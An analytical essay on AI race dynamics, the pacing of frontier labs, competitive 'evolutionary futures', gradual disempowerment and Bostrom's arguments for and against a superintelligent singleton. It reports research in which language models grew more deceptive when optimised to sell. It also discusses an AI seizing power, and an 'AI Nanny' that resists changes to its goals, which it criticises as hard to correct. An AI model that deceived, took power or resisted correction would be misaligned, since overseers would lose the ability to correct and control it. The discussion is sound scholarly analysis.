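In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, although its commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. In Washington, supporters of tighter chip controls are backing three further bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei requests all three in his second essay. Each government may regard its own controls as defensive, but to the other side they look like an attempt to win, which is how a security dilemma begins.

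### Did anything slow down?

Amodei's definition of pacing makes it hard to tell whether a company is doing it. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". A company could release a better model every month and still say it was pacing, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

The companies kept releasing models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model it had slowed down in August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Much of the work on these models probably took place before September, so the releases are weak evidence about what the companies decided afterwards.

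Figures on training do not show a slowdown either. OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, and the evaluation organisation METR calculated from it that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. METR's figure covers most of the year and would not reveal a change in its last few months. OpenAI's plans are stronger evidence. In September it said it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although automated research was what most worried the employees who signed the July statement.

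Spending on data centres remained very high. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that the construction under way was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Companies commit this money years ahead, so they have a reason to keep developing models that will use the data centres.

Anthropic did keep its most specific promise. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work there. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evaluators with real access could help companies trust each other's promises to slow down, because they could check whether those promises were kept. But in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors,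 who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He also remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Mowshowitz finds a deeper conflict in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so they don't justify the extra speed.

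A coordinated pause remains an idea. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, but warned against a delay by the United States alone. The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a freeze isn't achievable for now. But if everyone with the power to stop sets the same condition, someone still has to propose a way to meet it.

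### Doubts about the race and about slowing it

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that talk of "winning" is too vague. A country with a higher benchmark score still needs minerals, factories, engineers and energy to build drones, and many advantages may disappear with the next model release. He also worries that Amodei's essay treats AI as something that could escape human control, but as a weapon that people can control when it discusses China. If nobody can control the most powerful systems, it hardly matters which country builds them first.

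This is a good reason to ask what a three-month lead is worth, but it does not show that the race is imaginary, because companies and governments respond to the lead they think matters. The United States, for example, built missiles to close a missile gap that did not exist.

Other critics suspect that slowing down would mainly protect the leading companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

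Amodei gave these critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But self-interest does not fully explain why Altman agreed, since Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI at the time. It also does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. The companies' self-interest is a better argument against letting them write the rules, which is Karpf's main point. He thinks a race to the bottom is a real danger and therefore does not want the industry to police itself.

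Bessent and Trump see losing to China as the greater danger, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Whether they are right depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with an AI disaster, and on how much a slowdown would change the chance of each. Suppose that racing brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster and a 10 per cent chance that China wins, while slowing down changes these to 5 and 30 per cent (all invented figures). Slowing down then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 20, so racing is better only if a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as the disaster. Given these numbers, someone who thinks that "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory will choose to race, while someone who thinks the disaster could mean human extinction probably won't.

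The calculation also assumes that China would wait to see who wins. Bauschard cites a warning from *Foreign Policy*'s research arm that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent. This would be the commitment problem Fearon describes, with China as the state about to lose ground.

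## Competition that leads where nobody chose to go

Unlike a race to build a technology, which ends when somebody wins, some competition can continue for thousands of years and gradually change how everyone lives. Bostrom includes this in his list of dangers as undesirable competition and evolution. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or wanting to do harm, because the ways of living that spread fastest aren't necessarily the ones people like best.

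### How farming spread

Farming may be the largest example so far. It produces more food from the same area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers seem to have been worse nourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers. A band that disliked farming could refuse to do it, but could not stop its neighbours from farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

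Assadi claims only that this is a plausible reading of the evidence. Part of it is well supported in Europe, where ancient DNA shows that the early farmers descended mainly from people who had come from Anatolia. In the Near East, however, the first farmers descended largely from local foragers, so people there must have taken up farming without newcomers replacing them. They may well have wanted to farm, since stored grain is useful in a bad year and the drawbacks could have taken generations to appear.

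The evidence about health is also less clear than it looks. Early farmers' skeletons tend to be shorter than foragers' and show more tooth decay and disease. But in 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that many illnesses mark the bones only if the person survives for a while, so damaged skeletons can come from the healthier population. We can be fairly confident that farmers outnumbered and displaced many foragers, but we can only guess whether most people would have rejected farming if they could have chosen for everyone.

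### What a small difference in growth can do

Suppose two groups share the world. One spends part of its income on things it enjoys, and its wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The other reinvests everything it can and grows by 3 per cent, but starts with only 1 per cent of the total. The ratio of the fast group's wealth to the slow group's rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year:

| Years | Fast group's share of the total | Slow group's wealth compared with the start |
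|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | The same |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7 times |
| 250 | 10% | 141 times |
| 471 | 50% | About 11,000 times |
| 942 | 99% | About 126 million times |

The slow group becomes enormously rich but still ends up with 1 per cent of the total. Growth like this cannot continue on a finite planet. If the total is fixed, as the supply of good farmland nearly is, and the fast group keeps the same relative advantage, the slow group's holdings shrink in absolute terms, from 99 per cent of the land to 1 per cent.

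Making the fast group rarer at the start only delays the result. If it begins as one part in a billion of the total, it reaches half after about 2,100 years instead of 471.

### Minds that people could copy

Human populations change slowly, partly because children take so long to grow up. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) imagines removing that limit through "uploading", which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An upload could copy itself almost immediately, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads could double in days. If the growth rates in the table were weekly instead of yearly, the fast group would have half of everything in about nine years.

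People today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted that would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, and hardly anyone does. Because people have limited interest in reproducing and do it slowly, economies have grown faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. Uploads that wanted to multiply would reverse this, because unrestricted copying is exponential, while even a civilisation expanding into space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to a power of time. Average income would fall to roughly the cost of keeping a mind running.

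Bostrom describes two ways in which such an economy could remove what people value. In one, uploads compete by outsourcing their own mental skills. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally a module to make its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people knit their own cardigans, but more efficient rivals gradually replace them. The most efficient arrangement might contain nothing resembling a person, and perhaps nothing conscious, so the economy could be rich and technically brilliant with nobody to benefit from it.

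In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do dull, repetitive work all the time, because humour, friendship and music no longer help anyone compete. One objection is that evolution produced these things, possibly as signals, much as a peacock's large tail signals good health. Bostrom replies that many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to reproduce. An auditor might also certify a mind's qualities more efficiently by inspecting it, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

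Minds might work best with roughly the human combination of modules, because a language module has to fit the mathematics module it works with. Bostrom accepts this possibility and argues only that nobody has good grounds for being confident of it. Nobody knows whether unconscious software could do everything that conscious minds do, either. The argument therefore shows that competition could eliminate consciousness, but gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

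### Why one country could not stop it

Preventing ruthless competitors from ever existing would be hard. Error-correcting codes could eliminate almost all copying mistakes, but minds would still change as they learned or combined modules in new ways. Bostrom also assumes that some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to spread. Very few such people would be enough, as the arithmetic above shows.

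Governments could instead change the incentives by taxing the outsourcing of mental skills and subsidising minds that keep a fuller life. Without such a policy, even people who cared about preserving these minds would each have a reason to leave the expense to others. But the tax and subsidy would also lower a country's output. If only one country adopted them, it would become the slow group in the table, and selection would then operate between countries. Its government might foresee this and abandon the policy long before any rival overtook it.

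Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it alone would have no competitors to fall behind. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. His argument therefore supports worldwide coordination of some kind, but not specifically rule by one machine. He also says that nobody knows whether the bad outcome is the default, and that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

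### Burning the cosmic commons

The same process could operate in space, where nobody yet owns anything. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models a civilisation that spreads by sending out "seeds", craft that settle at a star or another source of materials, build a colony and launch more seeds. He assumes that the first seed to arrive keeps the site, because property rights would be very hard to enforce against settlers travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

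Suppose seeds travel 10 light years at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives the trip. A patient colony waits 100 years and launches 4,000 seeds, so on average it founds four new colonies. A hasty colony waits only 60 years, when it can launch only 1,000 seeds, and on average founds one. But the hasty settlers advance 10 light years every 80 years, while the patient ones take 120. After 12,000 years the hasty settlers are 1,500 light years from home and the patient ones only 1,000, so the hasty settlers have already taken every good site ahead of the patient ones.

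In Hanson's model, a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives, so it founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If *G* is above 1, settlers could leave slightly earlier or travel slightly further and still replace themselves, and those who did would pull ahead. *G* therefore falls to 1 at the very front, where each colony founds only one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches, and settlers use all the rest of their wealth for speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

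Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gives this picture at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants in a million years. He also describes a less bleak possibility, in which defending a settled site is much easier than conquering it. A few settlers who stayed behind could then keep their site indefinitely and repopulate the area around it. The regions behind the frontier would be full of life, and competition at the frontier would have little effect on how their inhabitants lived.

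The result also depends on many generations passing. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range settlement that has few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to act. If the fast group's advantage in the earlier table applied once per generation, its share would rise only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent over ten generations.

### Races that everyone wants to stop, and races that some enjoy

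Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made this kind of argument popular. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that nobody can stop, even if everyone in them hates them. When people compete for one thing, they can sometimes win more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. In the end the competitors are about where they started relative to each other, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

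Alexander illustrates this with rats on an island that has plenty of food. At first they have time to make art. Once their population reaches the limit of the food supply, the rats who give up art to look for food leave more offspring, until no artists remain.

Batu El and James Zou found a similar trade-off in 2025, in a study that the blog Language Log discusses in *"Moloch's bargain"?*. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences. When the models sold goods, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Because the customers were simulated, this is only weak evidence about real markets.

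*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that the result would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This is a reasonable point about people who deal with each other repeatedly, and it fits Elinor Ostrom's findings about shared pastures and irrigation. It is a weaker answer to selection over many generations. If the remaining 5 per cent of generosity slows growth, selection will reduce it too, unless generous people gain enough from cooperating with each other to offset the slower growth.

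In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised Alexander's essay for mixing two problems. The first is an ordinary arms race, which would end if both sides had an agreement they could trust. The second arises if some competitors, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", want only to grow and consume. They would refuse an agreement to slow down, because they lose nothing they care about by racing.

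Competitors with other goals could often copy the winning strategy. Two civilisations could expand equally fast, one planning to build happy societies and the other paperclips, and differ only in how they later used their resources. This might fail against locusts, which would burn a whole galaxy if that made the next trip 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy later would hesitate. How much the locusts would gain depends on physics that nobody knows well. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from arising or growing powerful, and he finds the control this would take frightening.

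### When economies and states stop needing people

Uploads and starships are remote, but people could lose control of their future through a much more ordinary process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe gradually, without a sudden breakthrough or a machine trying to seize power. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cheaper and better AI would reduce each of these dependencies.

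Companies might replace their staff with AI because their competitors are doing the same. The former workers would have less to spend, so other companies would have less reason to make what those workers want. The government would collect more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, which would give it more reason to listen to the companies. Some governments funded by oil already care less about what their citizens think because they don't depend on taxing them. If machines also replaced police and soldiers, protests and strikes would no longer threaten anyone in power. Each of these decisions could be sensible and legal, and a country that refused to automate might fall behind the others.

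People who lost their jobs to AI could still keep some influence. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive in the long run, but distinguishes who does the work from whose values it serves. A parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, but the guard still serves the parent's purposes. People who owned AI systems, or shares in the companies that did, could be in a similar position. Their influence would then depend on property rights, and governments that no longer needed them would have less reason to protect those rights.

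*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. The assumption matters because disempowerment would take time, and people losing their incomes might use the votes they still had to tax AI, share its profits or slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues do not think disempowerment is inevitable either, but they believe preventing it would take substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

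### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle let people choose their future:

| Condition | How it could help | Historical parallel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government | It could ban practices that win but that nobody wants | None on a world scale | It would have to last |
| Strong multilateral coordination | Rivals could give up such practices together | The phase-out of CFCs | Rivals must trust or check each other |
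| Strong defensive advantage | Groups could safely ignore their rivals | Foragers on remote islands | New technology can end the advantage |

People on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could go on hunting and gathering without ruling their rivals or making an agreement with them, because farmers had no ships that could reach the islands. Isolation might offer similar protection in the very distant future, when the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A society that valued something besides growth could compete hard until then and enjoy its resources afterwards, if it was patient enough and its values survived the competition.

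Coordination has worked on a much smaller scale, for example among the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who agreed to take turns at the best spots. But their agreement had to cover only one fishery, whereas an agreement to prevent an evolutionary future would have to cover every practice that gave someone a lasting advantage, including those nobody has invented yet.

A world government could fail by ending too soon. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a small fraction of the time that the Earth can support life.

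Assadi uses the three conditions to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three probabilities on the right are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented figures), the minimum is 21 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, someone would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident that each condition in turn fails, or almost certain that one of them does. Assadi reduces the result by the chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first.

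The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail. If selection is too slow to matter, or if the most competitive way of life happens to be one that people like, the true probability could be lower than the supposed minimum. Still, it is hard to be very confident about any of the three conditions over such long periods, so Assadi seems right that nobody can dismiss the possibility.

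Assadi points out that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to prevent an evolutionary future is less likely to succeed.

### Would an unchosen future be so bad?

Hanson describes life on the space frontier as no easier than the lives of most wild animals, or of most people through history who had barely enough to live on. But he thinks the colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it, and he neither recommends that future nor warns against it. People alive today are also the result of unplanned competition, and most would not give up farming and everything that followed from it to live as foragers.

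Bostrom calls this view Panglossian, after Voltaire's incurable optimist, when it assumes that evolution will keep leading to good outcomes because it has done so in the past. Anyone who examines evolution's record must live on a planet where it produced thinking beings, so the record would look encouraging even if that outcome were very rare.

Carlsmith doubts that even a world of locusts would be worthless. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself. He is less hopeful that they would be kind to the weak. Assadi thinks an evolutionary future might count as an existential catastrophe even if it contained much that was good, because it could still fall far short of what people might have achieved.

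For now, wealth shields people from a good deal of competitive pressure. A country that can feed everyone several times over can have parks, long holidays and even bad policies and still survive. Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them more competitive. Competition in real markets is also much weaker than the perfect competition of economic theory.

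This freedom may not last. If finite resources can support only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Rapid technological change also protects people for now, because the most competitive way to run a country keeps changing before it can spread everywhere. Once technology stopped improving, the most competitive way would have time to spread. Neither change seems close in an economy of ordinary people, but minds that can be copied could use up a surplus very quickly.

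Competition also corrects errors, a benefit that a singleton might lose. Companies that make bad products lose customers, and governments with ruinous policies can see their neighbours doing better. But competition corrects only the errors that make a group less competitive. If early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, competition didn't correct that, because the farmers were still taking over the land.

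## What a superintelligent singleton would solve, and what it would put at risk

A singleton has no rival in its world, but it could take forms other than a world government. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would only keep the peace and enforce a few other background conditions. The inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what a singleton did. A world with no central governing body might also count as a singleton if all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, or if followers of one moral code favoured each other until everyone else found it worth joining.

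Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding its own powers. Only some singletons would have these faults. Any singleton could, by definition, solve global coordination problems, but it might choose not to. For example, a world dictator might let the provinces fight because he enjoyed watching them.

### War, races, commons and evolution

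Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the side that strikes first survives almost unscathed. He writes that effective global governance makes the solution trivial, because the authority can forbid every state to strike. It could order both sides to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect both sides as intrusively as necessary, or keep its own arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild one. Under a singleton, no state could refuse inspectors the way the Soviet Union did in 1946.

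A singleton could end a technology race by waiting. Without a rival, physicists who saw a small chance of igniting the atmosphere could have taken ten more years to study the risk. The singleton would still have to know about every laboratory capable of the work, including secret ones.

A singleton could use taxes to protect shared resources. In the earlier example of ten countries, each saves 0.7 by making no effort, so taxing that choice at more than 0.7 would lead all ten to make the effort. The singleton would not have to run any country's energy policy.

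A singleton could also use taxes to stop fast-growing groups from displacing everyone else, an approach Bostrom describes as reshaping the population's "fitness function". If one group's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and another's by 2, a yearly tax of just under 1 per cent of the faster group's wealth keeps their shares constant. In space, a singleton could assign each star to an owner before anyone set out, so that settlers gained nothing by hurrying. But it would have to keep collecting the tax and enforcing ownership of the stars for as long as anyone wanted to expand.

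Bostrom adds extreme inequality to the list. A state or small group that first built a decisive technology could harm everyone else or take enormous resources for itself. A singleton formed beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. Bostrom notes, however, that the privileged group might itself become a singleton, so a singleton could also cause the inequality.

### What the definition does not guarantee

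Defining a singleton does not show that an AI could ever become one. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists several researchers who doubt that one AI project could outpace all the others.

A superintelligent singleton would not necessarily rule well. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine clever enough to govern the world might still have a terrible goal, or pursue a harmless one in a terrible way. Brundage repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy and might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". If there were many powers, one of them might be able to intervene.

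The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Bostrom exaggerates. His paper *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) argues that arguments like Bostrom's show that very bad outcomes are possible, but people often discuss these outcomes as if they were likely. This complaint is fair, but it does little to support a singleton, because giving a machine permanent control requires good evidence that it will behave well.

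The AI would also have to stay united. A superintelligence would probably run as many copies, and even identical copies can have conflicting goals. Copies that all aim to keep the world at peace would agree, but copies that each aim to raise their own score would be rivals. They could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the kind of coordination problem the single AI was supposed to end.

The AI would also have to make sure that each better version it built of itself kept its goals, which is the same problem people face in building the AI. If each replacement carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious change to the goals, the original goals would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 replacements. Distance would also make supervision harder. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so an AI on Earth would wait more than eight years for a colony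 there to answer a question. Bostrom accepts that a government of the Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

### Which technology should come first

Bostrom uses the claim about coordination to argue for building superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5 per cent chance, and that a good superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then 90 per cent if superintelligence comes first, but 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9) if nanotechnology does, because humanity would have to survive each danger in turn.

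The argument supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology only if people would not learn much about AI safety during a delay. In this example, nanotechnology should come first if the delay would lower the risk from superintelligence to below about 5.3 per cent.

It is part of a broader principle that Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage finds the principle hard to disagree with but complains that the book gives little idea of which technologies belong in each group. Bostrom was more specific in 2019, when he advised researchers not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because the harm from a cheaper route to bomb material would outweigh the benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power. He advised them to work instead on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons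 programmes.

### State risks and step risks

The best timing depends on how much of the danger is state risk, which accumulates with time, and how much is step risk, which people run only once. Getting out of a dangerous state sooner always lowers the total state risk, but hurrying through a dangerous step may not help. Bostrom compares such a step to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

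Suppose failures of coordination bring a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and a good singleton would end this risk. The chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 95.1 per cent. Having the singleton 50 years sooner therefore avoids a risk of about 4.9 per cent, so haste is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a bad AI by less than 4.9 percentage points. The exact limit is a little lower, because surviving the 50 years doesn't help if the later AI turns out bad. If the later AI had a 10 per cent chance of being bad, the limit would be about 4.4 points.

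*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also compares the risk from superintelligence with total existential risk. Toby Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to a risk of roughly 7 per cent over the next century, or a little under 0.1 per cent a year. The invented figure is therefore about the right size if Ord's estimates are sound and a singleton could prevent nearly all of those other disasters.

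The largest risk on Ord's list, however, is AI, and much of that risk may come from competitors rushing to build it. A superintelligent singleton would come too late to solve this coordination problem, the most important on the list, because people would already have taken the most dangerous step under competitive pressure.

### How long to wait

Deciding when to build superintelligence usually means choosing among many possible dates. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers when to launch an AI if safety research makes it less dangerous over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the added research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's background risk lowers the chance of surviving until launch.

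If the AI risk is 10 per cent today and falls by a twentieth of its remaining level each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait before launching is about 32 years. By then the AI risk is about 1.9 per cent. With a background risk of 0.3 per cent a year, the best wait is about 12 years, and with 1 per cent a year it is best to launch immediately. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. He also worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept more risk, so better safety techniques might simply lead them to launch earlier.

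In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because people will die of old age without it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they would have about 1,400 years left. On these figures, launching immediately would raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

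When safety improves with time, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the AI risk today, *r* is the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). A result below zero means launching immediately. The same formula gives the best wait for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, if *m*<sub>0</sub> becomes the yearly background risk to humanity and *m*<sub>1</sub> becomes zero. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and AI risk again falling by a twentieth a year, the answers are far apart:

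| AI risk today | Best wait for the lifespans of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 32 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 64 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 75 years |

Bostrom examined only the first aim in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had left the aim of minimising existential risk for later work "which might never get done", and that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still interprets the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

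The paper's advice is more cautious than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until artificial general intelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most from studying the finished system. His calculations require a superintelligence that cures diseases, but it would not need to be a singleton to do so.

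### Policing dangerous inventions

Bostrom has also considered remedies other than superintelligence. For a vulnerable world, in which some invention would devastate civilisation by default, he proposes that states have enough preventive policing to stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out an attack, and that global governance be strong enough to stop states from fighting, racing or refusing to police their own citizens.

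Policing would have to stop almost every attempt to use a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred by punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried once, and a single success could end civilisation, keeping the total risk below 10 per cent would require each attempt to have less than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of getting past the police. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon could be so destructive that even a handful of users would be enough.

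Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI would analyse the recordings in real time and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 worldwide, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for each of the 8,000 who were really dangerous. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

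Surveillance within each country would not stop wars between countries, and might make them worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people. He also doubts that governments could safely wait for a dangerous invention to appear before building a surveillance system, because building one would take years and they might have only days or hours of warning. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that its existence would make oppression more likely.

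None of this requires a machine to be in charge, but the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that human governments could not do it. In Torres's view, as dangerous technologies become cheaper and easier to use, they give small groups the power to do enormous harm and weaken the states that are supposed to stop those groups. Torres concluded that more state surveillance would therefore fail, and that the only plausible escape was a world government run by a friendly superintelligence.

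The word "only" in Torres's conclusion is hard to justify. Bostrom mentions narrower measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. These measures would not stop every possible weapon, but they might stop the ones that people actually invent. The conclusion also depends on somebody knowing how to make a superintelligence friendly, and Torres presented the argument as a reason to prioritize that problem.

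In 2012, Goertzel proposed a more limited ruler, which he called an AI Nanny. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but it would control a large force of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its main task would be to stop people from building anything that could destroy humanity, including a more powerful AI, until they understood the dangers better. It would resist changes to its own goals, avoid actions that most people would oppose, and hand over power within a fixed period (Goertzel suggested 200 years). He offered the idea for study and was not sure of it as a plan.

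Some of these requirements conflict. An AI that resists changes to its goals is hard to correct if its designers made a mistake. It would also need to be powerful enough to defeat every attempt to build a rival, yet still give up that power on schedule. By then nobody could force it to, so people would be relying on its design to ensure that it did.

### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom himself raised the most obvious objection, which is that a singleton that goes bad would harm a whole civilisation, whereas a state that goes bad harms one country. Other countries limit the damage a bad government can do, because they can invade or overtake the country it rules, and its people can emigrate or import better technology. None of this would be possible under a singleton.

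Having many states instead of a singleton protects people against a universal tyranny, but makes it likely that at least one state will be a danger to the others. Suppose each of twenty independent states has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a dangerous tyranny. The chance that all twenty do is practically zero, while a singleton with the same weakness would have a 5 per cent chance of putting the whole world under tyranny. But the chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 64 per cent, and that one might start a war. The states would also not be fully independent, because ideologies cross borders, so the chance of all twenty becoming tyrannies is higher than this calculation suggests.

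Bostrom replies that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies. This would keep some of the benefits of experiment, since people could compare the results and move between societies. But the variety would depend on the singleton's permission, so it would be less secure than variety that nobody has the power to abolish. Bostrom concedes that a world government controlled by a harmful ideology or interest group might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. A singleton that preserved variety would also have to stop competition between its societies from becoming the evolutionary contest that the singleton was meant to prevent.

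### Would a tyranny last?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that the worst totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had two weaknesses. Their leaders died, and the successors were often less committed, as happened after Stalin and Mao. These governments also had freer and richer neighbours, whose example undermined belief in the system. Longer lives and better ways of detecting disloyalty could remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

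That figure allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so Caplan's estimate for a world with a singleton would have to be higher. The figure is also one person's guess. The observation about neighbours assumes a human ruler who needs people to believe in the system, or at least to obey it, but an AI with its own robots might not need people to do either.

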